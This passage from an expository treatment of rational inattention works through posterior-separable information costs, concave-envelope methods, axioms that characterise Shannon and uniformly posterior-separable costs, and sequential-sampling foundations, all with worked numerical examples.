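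1. For each action, subtract $G$ from its expected payoff. The expected payoff is a straight line in the belief and $G$ is convex, so the result is a hump. $N$ is the highest of the humps at each belief.
2. Draw the smallest concave function that lies on or above $N$ everywhere, known as the concave envelope. Where $N$ dips between two humps, the envelope bridges the dip with a straight line.
3. Look at the envelope above the prior. If it coincides with $N$ there, learning nothing is optimal. If the prior lies under a straight bridge, the best posteriors are the points where the bridge touches $N$.

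No experiment can give her more than the envelope's height at the prior. The average of $N$ over the posteriors is at most the average of the envelope, which is at most the envelope's height at the prior because the envelope is concave. She can attain this height with the experiment whose posteriors are at the two ends of the bridge, since the bridge joins two points of $N$ and meets the envelope at the prior. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed this technique for games in which one player knows more than the other. Economists also use it in the theory of Bayesian persuasion, where a sender designs information to influence someone else's choice.

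### A guess with a safe alternative

Let two states be equally likely, and let $p$ be the probability of state 1. A correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one 0. The agent can also take a safe action that pays $w$ in both states. She has the Shannon cost with multiplier $\kappa=1/\ln 4\approx 0.721$, normalised to be zero at the prior:

$$G(p)=\kappa\,[\ln 2-H(p)].$$

Consider the two guesses alone. The net payoff from guessing state 1 is $p-G(p)$, which has the slope

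$$1-\kappa\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The slope is zero when $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln 4$, that is, at $p=0.8$. The hump's height there is $0.8-0.721\times0.193=0.661$. The hump for guessing state 2 is its mirror image, with the same height at $p=0.2$. Between the two peaks the envelope is a horizontal line at 0.661. The prior of 0.5 lies under this line, so the agent runs the 80% test, which moves her belief to 0.8 or 0.2, and then guesses. Her payoff is 0.661 after costs, compared with 0.5 from a blind guess.

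The safe action's hump is $w-G(p)$, which peaks at the prior with height $w$. If $w$ is below 0.661, the whole hump lies under the horizontal line, and the agent ignores the safe action. If $w$ is above 0.661, the peak rises above the line. The envelope is then symmetric around 0.5, so it reaches its maximum there, at $w$, and the agent takes the safe action and learns nothing. No value of $w$ makes her learn a little less and take the safe action when her evidence is weak.

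The line touches all three humps, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, only when $w$ equals 0.661. She is then indifferent between running the test, taking the safe action and tossing a coin to decide between them, and an optimal plan can include all three actions only at this value of $w$. De Oliveira and Mensch would call a safe payoff of 0.661 the ignorance equivalent of the two guesses, meaning an action she values as much as the chance to learn and then guess. She will therefore never choose a new action that pays less than 0.661 in both states.

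With a different prior, the agent may use both the safe action and a guess. Let $w=0.7$. The envelope now has a straight bridge from a belief of 0.546 on the safe hump to 0.828 on the hump for guessing state 1. An agent with a prior of 0.6 is under this bridge, so she learns. About 81% of the time she ends at 0.546 and takes the safe action, and otherwise she ends at 0.828 and guesses state 1. If her prior moves within the bridge, the two posteriors stay the same and only their probabilities change. This requires a uniformly posterior-separable cost, because otherwise the humps would shift with the prior.

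### More than two states

With three states the bridge becomes part of a plane, and with more states part of a hyperplane, but the same rule applies. Caplin and colleagues prove that a plan is optimal exactly when some hyperplane lies on or above the net payoff of every action at every belief and touches an action's net payoff at each posterior where she takes that action.

For computation it helps to choose the probabilities $P(a\mid i)$ of each action in each state directly. Denti shows that under any posterior-separable cost this is a concave maximisation problem with finitely many unknowns, so first-order conditions are enough to identify an optimum. Under the Shannon cost they have the explicit solution that Matějka and McKay found:

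$$P(a\mid i)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,i)/\kappa}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,i)/\kappa}},$$

where $P(a)$ is the overall frequency of action $a$. These frequencies solve a smaller problem, which is to maximise

$$\kappa\sum_i q_i\ln\Big(\sum_a P(a)\,e^{u(a,i)/\kappa}\Big),$$

and the maximum equals the agent's payoff after costs.

In the example $e^{1/\kappa}=4$, and by symmetry she makes each guess half the time. By the formula, she guesses correctly with probability $4/(4+1)=0.8$, and the smaller problem gives a payoff of $\kappa\ln 2.5=0.661$, as before. She would also use a new action that pays $u_1$ in state 1 and $u_2$ in state 2 exactly when $4^{u_1}+4^{u_2}>5$. A safe action meets this condition when $w$ exceeds 0.661.

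Bloedel and colleagues extend this two-step method to all posterior-separable costs and some others, but the formulas are rarely as simple. They know of no closed form for the function that replaces the exponential under the neighbourhood-based costs or the KL cost, so an economist who uses those costs will usually have to solve the conditions numerically.

### No more actions than states

With two states, the agent in the example never needs more than two of her three actions. More generally, for every posterior-separable cost and any number of states, some optimal plan uses no more actions than there are states.

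The proof shifts probability between posteriors. Suppose there are $n$ states and an optimal plan leads to $K>n$ posteriors $p^1,\dots,p^K$ with probabilities $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$. These are more than $n$ vectors in an $n$-dimensional space, so there are numbers $d_1,\dots,d_K$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_k d_k\,p^k=0.$$

The probabilities in each posterior add up to 1, so the $d_k$ add up to 0. If the agent changes each $\tau_k$ to $\tau_k+\varepsilon d_k$ for a small positive or negative $\varepsilon$, the result is still a probability distribution that averages to the prior. Her payoff changes by $\varepsilon\sum_k d_k N(p^k)$. This sum must be zero, because otherwise one sign of $\varepsilon$ would make her better off and the original plan would not have been optimal. She can therefore keep shifting probability, with no change in her payoff, until one posterior has probability zero.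 Repeating this leaves at most $n$ posteriors, with one action at each. An extreme point of the feasible set is a distribution that cannot be shifted in both directions like this.

In the example with $w=0.661$, the shift moves probability from the belief of 0.5 equally to 0.2 and 0.8. This leaves her payoff unchanged, so she can drop the safe action. With the opposite shift, she could drop both guesses instead.

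The bound also means that adding an action can make the agent stop using an old one. If she can choose a hedge that pays 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, as well as the two guesses, she uses it because $4^{0.9}+4^{0.4}=5.22$ exceeds 5, even though the hedge is worth only 0.65 at even odds. She takes the hedge when her belief in state 1 is 0.645, guesses state 2 when it is 0.185, and never guesses state 1. Her payoff net of the information cost rises from 0.661 to 0.682.

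The proof works because mixture linearity makes the payoff linear in the probabilities $\tau_k$. Sims's fixed capacity is not mixture linear. A mixture of an experiment that exceeds the capacity and one that uses almost none of it can be feasible, although the average of their costs is infinite. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) gives a version of the result for a sender with limited capacity, who may need one more posterior than there are states.

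The same thing happens to the agent in the example if she faces a limit of 0.1 on mutual information instead of a cost per unit. With a safe payoff of 0.661, her best plan is to run the 80% test 52% of the time, which exactly reaches the limit, and to take the safe action otherwise. Under this limit she uses all three actions, the safe one and both guesses, for every safe payoff between about 0.61 and 1, not just at one exact value.

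We can therefore use the bound to test posterior separability as a whole without knowing $G$. Laboratory subjects sometimes violate the bound. To accommodate recent experimental evidence, Bordoli and Iijima (2025) derive mixture-convex costs from axioms that allow departures from posterior separability.

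## The choice patterns that single out posterior-separable costs

Every optimising agent satisfies the two Caplin–Dean conditions, whatever her cost of information. Any further axiom excludes some agents who also optimise but whose costs have a different form. If an agent with sensible information costs could violate such an axiom, then the axiom only describes the form of the cost function, and violating it is not a mistake.

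### When the prior moves

Among posterior-separable costs, Caplin and colleagues pick out the uniform ones with an axiom they call locally invariant posteriors. Suppose that at prior $q$ the agent takes each action $a$ at a posterior $p^a$. Now change the prior to any weighted average of some or all of these posteriors,

$$q'=\sum_a \rho_a\,p^a,$$

where the weights $\rho_a$ are positive and add up to 1. Under the axiom, it must be optimal for her at $q'$ to take each of these actions with probability $\rho_a$, at the same posterior as before.

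The agent who guesses between two states for a prize of 1, with the Shannon cost and multiplier $1/\ln 4$, ends with a posterior of 0.8 or 0.2 on state 1 when her prior is 0.5. Since $0.6=\frac23(0.8)+\frac13(0.2)$, at a prior of 0.6 she should reach the same two posteriors, now with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Whichever state she names, she is still right 80% of the time. But her experiment is different, because she now names state 1 with probability 0.89 when it is true and 0.33 when it is false, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. At priors above 0.8, she guesses state 1 without learning anything.

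The axiom excludes an agent whose only way to learn is the 80% test. The test stays the same when her prior changes, so her posteriors change. At a prior of 0.6, they are 0.857 and 0.273. She is still choosing optimally given the test she has, so locally invariant posteriors cannot be a requirement of rationality.

With two states, the tangent line from the last section shows why, under the axiom, $G$ must be the same at every prior. Let the agent take action $a$ at belief $r$ and action $b$ at a lower belief $l$. A single straight line touches both humps, so the net payoffs have the same slope at the two beliefs. Therefore $G'(r)-G'(l)$ equals the slope of $a$'s expected payoff minus the slope of $b$'s, which depends on payoffs alone. If the same two beliefs are optimal for the same actions at another prior, the function $G$ for that prior has the same difference in slope. Since this applies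 to all pairs of beliefs and all priors, the functions can differ only by a linear term, which does not affect the cost.

Denti raises a hard case for uniformly posterior-separable costs. If an agent with such a cost learns the state for certain when the odds are even, she must also do so when she is almost sure of the state beforehand and the prize is slightly higher. For example, suppose she has the variance cost with multiplier 1 and the prize is 1. At a prior of 0.999, learning the state raises her expected payoff by only 0.001, but its cost falls to 0.000999, so she still learns it. Such a low cost might make sense for the effort of confirming something she already believes, but not for drilling a test well.

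An experimenter who changes only the prior and keeps the menu fixed cannot refute uniform posterior separability without a further assumption, as Denti also notes. The cost function could make the agent indifferent among all experiments. If $G(p)$ equals the most she can earn at belief $p$, her net payoff is zero at every belief, so every experiment is optimal at every prior. Caplin and colleagues require $G$ to be strictly convex, which rules this case out.

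### Merging states that have the same payoffs

The other axiom concerns how finely the economist divides the world into states. Caplin and colleagues called it invariance under compression in their working papers, and the published version replaces it with an axiom named Only Payoffs Matter. Suppose we merge states in any decision problem whenever each action has the same payoff across them. Under invariance under compression, the agent's choice probabilities in a merged state must equal her choice probabilities in each of the original states. She therefore behaves identically in any two states with the same payoffs, and moving prior probability from one to the other does not change her choice probabilities.

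Dean's *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* (2022) illustrates the axiom with two actions and two equally likely states. Action A pays 10 in state 1 and action B pays 10 in state 2. A second version splits state 2 into two states with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, and B pays 10 in both. Until a cost is specified, the agent might find the split version harder or easier.

With the Shannon cost and multiplier $10/\ln 4$, she is right 80% of the time in every state of both versions. With $G(p)=10\sum_i p_i^2$, she is right 75% of the time in both states of the first version. In the second version she is right 83% of the time in state 1, 92% of the time in the state with probability 0.2, and 78% of the time in the state with probability 0.3. The last two states don't differ in any way that matters to her, but her error rate is almost three times as high in the state with probability 0.3.

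The Shannon cost passes because of Matějka and McKay's choice formula. Under this formula, the probability of choosing an action in a state depends on the state only through its payoffs, and how often each action is chosen overall depends only on the total probability of each group of states with the same payoffs.

That no other uniformly posterior-separable cost passes is much harder to prove. Caplin and colleagues first show that, with at least four states, compression forces $G$ to be a sum of the form $\sum_i g(p_i)$. The remaining step is short. Suppose states 1 and 2 have the same payoffs and the agent takes actions $a$ and $b$. Shifting a little probability from state 2 to state 1 does not change the expected payoff of either action, and it must change the net payoff equally at both posteriors, because one plane touches both humps. Therefore

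$$g'(p^a_1)-g'(p^a_2)=g'(p^b_1)-g'(p^b_2).$$

Under compression each action is equally likely in the two states, so by Bayes' rule both posteriors have the same ratio $p_1/p_2$ as the prior. The difference $g'(x)-g'(y)$ must therefore depend only on the ratio $x/y$. This makes $g'$ a logarithm plus a constant, so $G(p)=\kappa\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ up to a linear term. Caplin and colleagues then use compression again to extend the result to three and two states.

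Only the multiplier $\kappa$ remains free, so one choice that involves learning fixes the agent's behaviour in every other problem. If two states are equally likely and she guesses correctly 80% of the time for a prize of 1, then $\kappa$ is 0.721 and she will guess correctly 94% of the time for a prize of 2.

In the version that Caplin and colleagues published, each axiom on its own narrows the posterior-separable class in a different direction. Locally invariant posteriors gives the uniform costs and Only Payoffs Matter gives the invariant ones, and only the Shannon cost belongs to both groups. An example of an invariant cost that is not uniform is

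$$C(\mu)=\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{q_i}\Big].$$

Merging two states with the same payoffs leaves this cost unchanged, provided the agent does not distinguish them. But the prior appears in the formula, and the agent's posteriors change with it. If $\kappa$ is 5/12 and the prize for a correct guess is 1, her posterior is 0.8 or 0.2 when the prior is 0.5, and 0.752 or 0.248 when the prior is 0.7.

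| Cost | Posteriors stay fixed as the prior moves between them | Merging states with the same payoffs changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | yes | yes |
| $G=\sum_i p_i^2$ | yes | no |
| Squares divided by the prior, as above | no | yes |

### States that look alike

Hébert and Woodford object that the Shannon cost ignores how similar two states are, and this objection also counts against compression. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) cites several earlier papers that make the same objection. Suppose a screen shows 100 balls, of which 20, 49, 51 or 80 are red with equal probability, and a subject wins a prize for naming the more common colour. The screens with 51 and 80 red balls have the same payoffs, so under compression she must be equally accurate on both. But a person would hardly ever be wrong about 80 red balls and would do little better than chance on 51.

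The axiom is harmless when states look alike and have the same payoffs, such as 51 and 52 red balls, since we would expect accuracy to differ little between them. It fails when grouping the states by payoff differs from grouping them by appearance.

Caplin and colleagues defend compression on normative grounds, as a property of an ideal machine for encoding the state. The agent gains nothing from telling apart two states with the same payoffs, so a well-designed machine would not spend resources on doing so. But a person does not choose which differences her eyesight makes easy to see, and if she notices 80 red balls without effort, ignoring what she sees would be foolish. Compression is thus a benchmark for how low the cost of learning could be, and an agent whose costs are already given has no obligation to satisfy it.

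### Replacing one belief at a time

The axioms so far narrow down a cost that is already posterior-separable. Caplin and colleagues identify the posterior-separable class itself with an axiom they call Separability. Suppose that, at a fixed prior, the agent chooses one distribution of posteriors in one problem and a different distribution in another, and the two distributions share at least one posterior. Separability requires that there be a menu for which she chooses the second distribution and takes the same actions at the shared posteriors as she did in the first problem.

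In the guessing example, she names state 2 at a belief of 0.2 and state 1 at 0.8. Suppose the economist wants her to keep the belief of 0.2 and replace 0.8 with 0.6. Under the Shannon cost, each state's posterior probability divided by $e^{u(a,i)/\kappa}$ must be the same across all the actions she takes. This ratio is 0.2 in both states when she names state 2, so the new action must satisfy $0.6/4^{u_1}=0.2$ and $0.4/4^{u_2}=0.2$. Its payoff must therefore be 0.79 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. If the menu consists of this action and the guess of state 2, she takes the new action three-quarters of the time, at a belief of 0.6, and otherwise guesses state 2, at 0.2.

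Separability excludes an agent whose cost is 1.87 times the square of mutual information. She too runs the 80% test for a prize of 1. But no safe action could lead her to guess only half of the time and still hold beliefs of 0.8 or 0.2 when she guesses. She would then be learning half as much, so the marginal cost of learning would halve, and she would want to be 94% sure before guessing. Someone who tires as she concentrates has a cost of roughly this kind, and her choices are optimal given that cost.

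Some posterior-separable cost explains the choices exactly when they satisfy Separability, the two Caplin–Dean conditions, three technical conditions and a condition called Completeness. Completeness requires that for every distribution of posteriors that rules out no state, there is some decision problem in which the agent uses it. The economist must also see every optimal choice when there are ties. No real data set is that rich, and since Separability requires only that a suitable menu exist, failing to find one does not refute it.

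### Reallocating beliefs between problems

Denti gives conditions that choices from a finite number of menus can violate. The general cycle condition reassigns whole experiments between decision problems, while Denti's condition, which Mensch and Malik call No Improving Posterior Cycles, reassigns individual posteriors from those experiments.

Hold the prior fixed, and let $B_k(p)$ be the most the agent can expect to earn in problem $k$ at belief $p$. Give each problem a weight $\alpha_k\ge 0$ and any distribution $\tau_k$ over the posteriors that her choices reveal in it. Then reassign the posteriors, so that problem $k$ receives a distribution $\nu_k$ with the same average belief as $\tau_k$, and the total quantity of each posterior, $\sum_k\alpha_k\tau_k$, stays the same. No such reassignment may raise the total payoff:

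$$\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_k}[B_k(p)]\;\ge\;\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu_k}[B_k(p)].$$

Denti proves that some posterior-separable cost explains the choices exactly when they satisfy this condition and have no improving action switches. The prices of beliefs explain why the condition is necessary. In each problem the agent's posteriors lie where the plane touches her net payoff, so no other distribution with the same average belief has a higher average of $B_k-G$. In the sum of these inequalities, each posterior appears equally often on both sides, so its price $G(p)$ cancels.

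For example, suppose an agent guesses which of two equally likely states is true. For a prize of 1, her belief in the first state ends at 0.3 or 0.7. For a prize of 2, it ends at 0.95 a quarter of the time and at 0.35 otherwise. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5% as the prize doubles, so her choices satisfy the general cycle condition, and some cost function explains them. But the belief of 0.35 is less extreme than the 0.3 she reached for the smaller prize.

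A belief of 0.35 is the average of 0.3, with weight 7/8, and 0.7, with weight 1/8. Suppose the economist moves this mixture to the problem with the prize of 2, moves the belief of 0.35 to the other problem in return, and makes the matching swap for the belief of 0.65. The expected payoff rises from 1.30 to 1.40 in the first problem and falls from 0.70 to 0.65 in the second. The total rises by 0.05, so no posterior-separable cost explains her choices. For guesses at even odds, Denti's condition amounts to requiring that no posterior for a higher prize lie strictly between the two posteriors for a lower one.

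The agent in this example may be rational. As the stakes rise, she may switch to a search that occasionally turns up strong evidence for state 1 and otherwise leaves her only moderately confident. This search may cost less than we would expect from considering separately each belief it can lead to.

An economist can check the condition by solving one linear program. Denti also proposes an index of how badly the data violate it, based on how large a share of each posterior the economist can reassign before the total payoff rises. The index does not show whether a cost function that is not posterior-separable could explain the data.

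If the priors can also differ between problems, the same condition characterises uniformly posterior-separable costs. Mensch and Malik adapt the condition to problems where the states are numbers and payoffs depend only on the expected state. They reassign expected values instead of whole posteriors, which gives a stronger condition for costs that depend only on the posterior mean.

### Recovering the cost

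The choices also reveal how large the cost is, provided the economist sees enough of them. The method of Caplin and colleagues equates marginal cost with marginal benefit. Suppose the economist gradually raises the prize for a correct guess and records the agent's accuracy. A small increase in accuracy is worth the prize times the increase, so the prize $r(x)$ at which she reaches accuracy $x$ is the marginal cost of accuracy at $x$. Adding up these marginal costs gives the cost of the 80% test:

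$$\int_{0.5}^{0.8} r(x)\,dx .$$

For the Shannon agent, $r(x)=0.721\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and the integral is 0.139. The calculation requires a prize for every accuracy level in the range of integration, but it does not assume that the cost is posterior-separable.

Denti measures the other area under the same curve. Adding up the agent's accuracy over prizes from 0 to 1 gives the value she places on the chance to learn and then guess for a prize of 1. For the Shannon agent it is 0.661. Since she earns 0.8 before costs, the test must cost $0.8-0.661=0.139$, and the two methods agree. For general menus, Denti scales all payoffs down towards those of a single fixed action and adds up the value of what the agent learns at each step. With a rich enough collection of menus, this determines the whole cost function among those with the three properties that choices cannot test. If the cost is posterior-separable,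 it determines $G$ up to a linear term.

The same areas show which of two agents has the higher cost of information. Her area is smaller for every menu and up to every scale, though her accuracy may still be higher at a particular prize.

When the cost is known to be posterior-separable, Caplin and colleagues recover it more simply by adding actions to the menu until the agent is indifferent between running an experiment and learning nothing. The cost of the experiment is then the difference between the expected payoffs with and without it. In the example, adding a safe action that pays 0.661 makes the agent indifferent, which again gives a cost of 0.139.

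### Two axioms on menus

Ignorance Equivalence, the first of the two axioms that de Oliveira and Mensch add for menus, requires every menu $F$ to have an ignorance equivalent, as the two guesses have in the safe payoff of 0.661. An ignorance equivalent of $F$ is a single action $h$ such that the agent is indifferent between having $h$ alone, having $F$, and having $F$ with $h$ added. For the two guesses at a prior of 0.6, it is the action that pays 0.79 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. Without any learning, this action is worth 0.675, the same as the two guesses net of the cost of learning. In general, when the cost is posterior-separable and smooth, the plane that touches the net payoffs gives the ignorance equivalent. If $G$ is normalised to be zero and flat at the prior, the payoff of $h$ in each state is the height of the plane at certainty of that state.

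The axiom excludes an agent with Sims's fixed capacity. With a limit of 0.1 on mutual information, she can guess correctly 72% of the time, so an action $h$ can match the two guesses only if its expected payoff is 0.72. If she has all three actions, then half of the time she can take $h$ without learning anything, and the other half she can use twice the information and guess correctly with probability 80.5%. This earns her 0.76 on average, so adding $h$ makes her strictly better off, and the guesses have no ignorance equivalent.

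Under their other axiom, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, an agent who is indifferent among the menus $F$, $G$ and the menu of actions common to both must also be indifferent between these and the menu that combines $F$ and $G$. This seems close to common sense, because if the actions $F$ adds to the common ones are useless, and so are those $G$ adds, they should be useless together.

Yet the agent who can only run the 80% test, at a cost of 0.1, violates this axiom. Suppose the two states are equally likely and she has a safe action that pays 0. A bet on state 1 pays 0.4 if she is right and −0.8 if she is wrong, so after a favourable result it is worth $0.8\times0.4-0.2\times0.8=0.16$. If this is her only bet, a favourable result comes half of the time, so the test earns 0.08, which is less than it costs. The same holds if she has only the mirror-image bet on state 2. With both bets,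 she can bet after either result, so the test earns 0.16 and costs 0.1. Each bet is irrelevant alone, but together they are worth 0.06. This can happen to anyone who buys tests at fixed prices, so the axiom, like Ignorance Equivalence, restricts the form of the cost and does not follow from optimisation.

The violation arises from a kink in the agent's cost. At even odds, this cost is posterior-separable, with $G(p)=|p-0.5|/3$ for beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8, so the net payoff from the safe action has a sharp peak at the prior. Many lines pass through that peak without going below the curve. One that slopes upward lies above the net payoff of the bet on state 1, and one that slopes downward lies above the net payoff of the bet on state 2, but none lies above both. If $G$ were smooth, the peak would be rounded and only the horizontal line could touch it without going below the curve. The net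 payoff of any bet that was useless alone would lie under that line, so any combination of such bets would be useless too.

The main theorem generalises this picture. A ranking that satisfies the seven axioms of de Oliveira and colleagues also satisfies these two exactly when the agent's cost is posterior-separable and, for every menu, only one plane touches the net payoffs from above at the optimum. The second requirement is equivalent to a mild form of smoothness. With two states, it means only that $G$ has no kink at the prior. With more states, $G$ may have kinks, as long as the optimal posteriors never all have kinks in a common direction that would let the plane tilt while still touching the net payoffs at each of them. If the same $G$ applies at every prior, it must be differentiable throughout the interior of its domain, because each belief is the prior in some problem.

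De Oliveira and Mensch also explain what each axiom rules out. Any cost with the three untestable properties is the maximum of a family of functions, each the expected value of some convex function of the posterior. For example, the square of mutual information $I$ is the maximum of $2mI-m^2$ over all numbers $m$, so its family consists of Shannon costs $2mI$, each with a constant $m^2$ subtracted. Ignorance Equivalence rules out the members with a nonzero constant subtracted. Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives then rules out having more than one remaining member.

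Smoothness at the prior also means that the first small piece of information costs almost nothing. For the Shannon agent, a test that is right 51% of the time costs 0.00014. The agent with only the 80% test can match it by running her test one time in thirty, which costs 0.0033, about 23 times as much. When two actions are nearly tied and little is at stake, the Shannon agent always learns a little before choosing, while the other agent often picks one without running her test.

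## Learning in steps, and whether costs may depend on the prior

The cost functions so far assign a cost to a whole experiment, but people usually learn in steps. A doctor orders a test, looks at the result and then decides whether to order another. If each test has a fee, the cost of reaching her final beliefs is the expected total of the fees.

Suppose two states are equally likely and the agent has a test that is right two-thirds of the time. She runs it until one result leads the other by two. After two runs the results agree with probability 5/9, and she stops with a belief of 0.8 in the state they favour. Otherwise they cancel out, and she starts again from 0.5. She needs $2\div\frac59=3.6$ runs on average, and she ends with the same beliefs as if she had run a test that is right 80% of the time once. Learning as much as the 80% test would tell her therefore costs her, on average, 3.6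 times the fee for one run.

### Watching a noisy process

Abraham Wald developed the theory of such stopping rules in the 1940s. Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs*, study the version in which the steps are infinitely small. The agent watches a process $Z$ that drifts upward at rate 1 in state 1 and downward at rate 1 in state 2, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time. Watching costs $c$ per unit of time, and she can stop at any time.

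The cost of her final beliefs follows in three steps.

1. By Bayes' rule, the log odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ change by $2/\sigma^2$ for each unit that $Z$ moves, so over a short time $dt$ their variance is $(4/\sigma^2)\,dt$. A small change in the log odds changes the belief by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the variance of the belief over that time is $\frac{4}{\sigma^2}\,p^2(1-p)^2\,dt$.
2. The belief is as likely to drift up as down, so the expected change in a convex function $G(p)$ comes only from its curvature. It equals half of $G''(p)$ times the variance, or $\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,G''(p)\,p^2(1-p)^2\,dt$.
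3. Choose $G$ so that this expected change is exactly the cost of watching, $c\,dt$:

$$G''(p)=\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{2\,p^2(1-p)^2}.$$

Integrating twice gives, up to a linear term,

$$G(p)=\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{2}\,(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At every moment, the agent's cost rises by the expected increase in $G$. Her expected total cost is therefore $\mathbb{E}[G(p)]-G(q)$, which is uniformly posterior-separable. Two stopping rules that lead to the same distribution of posteriors have the same expected cost. With two states, every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some stopping rule, although reaching certainty would take forever and has an infinite cost.

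Let $c\sigma^2/2=1$. Then $G$ is 0 at a belief of 0.5 and $0.6\ln 4=0.832$ at 0.8 or 0.2, so moving from one-half to 0.8 or 0.2 costs 0.832. This is also the KL divergence of the 80% test. When state 1 is true, the agent ends with log odds of $\ln 4$ with probability 0.8 and of $-\ln 4$ with probability 0.2, which averages 0.832, and the evidence builds up at a constant average rate. The same reasoning applies to the test that is right two-thirds of the time. One run has a divergence of 0.231, and 3.6 runs make 0.832. For any experiment, the Wald cost equals

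$$q_1\,D(\mu_1\|\mu_2)+q_2\,D(\mu_2\|\mu_1),$$

the KL divergence that the agent expects given her prior.

### Which price per minute gives which cost

If the price of watching can vary with the agent's current belief, the third step also works backwards. Any smooth $G$ results from the price

$$c(p)=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,G''(p)\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

per unit of time. For the Shannon cost, $G''(p)=1/[p(1-p)]$, so the price is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A minute of watching at a belief of 0.95 then costs 19% of what it costs at 0.5. Morris and Strack think that this might describe mental processing, but find it less natural when the agent gathers physical evidence.

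The Shannon and Wald costs lead to very different behaviour in an insurance problem from Morris and Strack. The agent divides one unit of consumption between two states before she knows which will occur. Her utility from consuming $x$ is $1-1/x$, so her relative risk aversion is 2. With the Shannon cost and a multiplier of 1.5, she learns nothing at even odds, but if she starts out 90% sure of state 1, she acquires information that leaves her either certain of it or with a belief of 0.54. She learns only when she is already fairly sure, because the Shannon cost of removing the last bit of doubt is so low. With the Wald cost and a multiplier of 0.2, she learns only if her prior is between about 0.1 and 0.9.

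### More than two states

With more than two states, many distributions of posteriors are out of reach for an agent who can only watch one process. Let the process $Z$ drift at rate $m_i$ in state $i$. Evidence between states $i$ and $j$ builds up in proportion to $(m_i-m_j)^2$, so states with similar drifts take longer to tell apart. While she waits for enough evidence to separate two similar states, she also collects evidence about all the others, whether she needs it or not.

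Hébert and Woodford (2018), in *Information Costs and Sequential Information Sampling*, let the agent choose at each moment which states to learn about, and so in which directions her beliefs will move and how fast. A constraint limits the total movement per unit of time, and it may weight movement between some pairs of states more heavily than between others. Delay costs her $\kappa$ per unit of time. If the weights come from the curvature of a convex function $G$, the constraint limits how fast $G$ can rise on average, say to $\chi$. Reaching a distribution of posteriors then takes at least $(\mathbb{E}[G(p)]-G(q))/\chi$ units of time. She therefore makes the same choices as someone who buys the whole experiment at once at a uniformly posterior-separable cost with multiplier $\kappa/\chi$. Heavier weights for similar states lead to the neighbourhood-based costs.

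An agent may only be able to repeat one fixed experiment, at a constant fee. Li and Liu (2026) show in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* that KL divergence determines how useful the experiment is when she draws many observations and can stop at any time. In their example, the agent buys labels from one of two pools. A crowd label is right 75% of the time. A label from the other pool is blank 90% of the time, and otherwise comes from an expert who is right 99.9% of the time. If she buys exactly twenty labels and then guesses between two equally likely states, she errs 0.9% of the time with the crowd and 6.1% with the experts. The experts do worse because sometimes all twenty of their labels are blank. If she can stop early or go on, and buys twenty labels on average, the error rates are 0.0017% with the crowd and 0.0005% with the experts. The experts now do better, in line with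 their higher KL divergence per label, which is 0.689 compared with 0.549 for the crowd.

Li and Liu also find what it costs to produce many independent copies of an experiment $\mu$ by sampling a source experiment $\nu$ at a fee of $c$ per observation. As the number of copies grows, the cost per copy approaches

$$c\sum_i q_i\,\max_{j\neq i}\frac{D(\mu_i\|\mu_j)}{D(\nu_i\|\nu_j)}.$$

In each state, the agent must sample until she has enough evidence against the alternative that takes longest to rule out. At a fee of 1, copies of the 80% test cost 1.51 each to produce from crowd labels and 1.21 from expert labels.

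With two states there is only one alternative, so the formula gives a prior-weighted sum of KL divergences, as in Morris and Strack's problem. With three or more states, producing two experiments together can cost less than producing them separately. Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely conditions, and the source separates every pair equally well. One test detects only condition 2, and an equally accurate test detects only condition 3. If each costs 1 per copy, producing both together costs 5/3 instead of 2, because when condition 1 is true the same observations provide evidence against both alternatives.

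### Direct and indirect costs

All of these models start from a particular way of learning, but *The Indirect Cost of Information* (Zhong, 2020) and *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information* (Bloedel and Zhong, 2020) allow any. They begin with a direct cost, which is the agent's cost of a single step and may depend on her belief at that moment. The indirect cost of an experiment is the lowest expected total cost of reproducing it through any sequence of steps. She may discard surplus information along the way.

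For some direct costs, learning in steps greatly reduces the total. An agent whose cost is the square of mutual information can run the 80% test with probability one-tenth and try again whenever she gets no result. Each attempt costs a hundredth of the full cost, and she needs ten attempts on average, so her expected total is a tenth of the full cost. As she makes the probability smaller, this total approaches zero, so the indirect cost is zero even though the direct cost is not. This assumes that she starts each attempt fresh. A person who tires over the whole session would not reduce her total this way.

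Bloedel and Zhong call a cost sequential learning-proof if no two-step strategy reproduces an experiment for less than its own cost. They prove that these are exactly the indirect costs. A cost has this property when an experiment higher in the Blackwell order never costs less and learning in one step never costs more than learning in two. It follows that running an experiment with probability $\lambda$ must cost exactly $\lambda$ times as much as running it for certain. If it cost less, repeating it until it gave a result would cost less than running the experiment outright. If it cost more, the agent could spend less by tossing a coin to decide whether to run the experiment.

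### When indirect costs are uniformly posterior-separable

Every uniformly posterior-separable cost is an indirect cost, because every way of splitting an experiment into steps costs the same. Zhong's proof of the converse, for costs that stay finite, is short. Let $F(q)$ be the cost of learning the state for certain from belief $q$. An agent who first runs experiment $\mu$ and then learns the state for certain ends up with the same knowledge as one who learns it straight away. If steps never matter to the total,

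$$F(q)=C(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[F(p)],$$

so $C(\mu)=F(q)-\mathbb{E}[F(p)]$, which is a uniformly posterior-separable cost with $G=-F$. Under the Shannon cost, $F$ is the entropy. From even odds, learning the state costs 0.693, of which the 80% test accounts for 0.193 and the remaining step for 0.500.

*When and what to learn in a changing world (2025)* uses this property to study when people learn. The cost in its model represents learning that happens too fast for the state to change. The agent gains nothing by spreading her learning over time, so she returns to a question only because the state may have changed.

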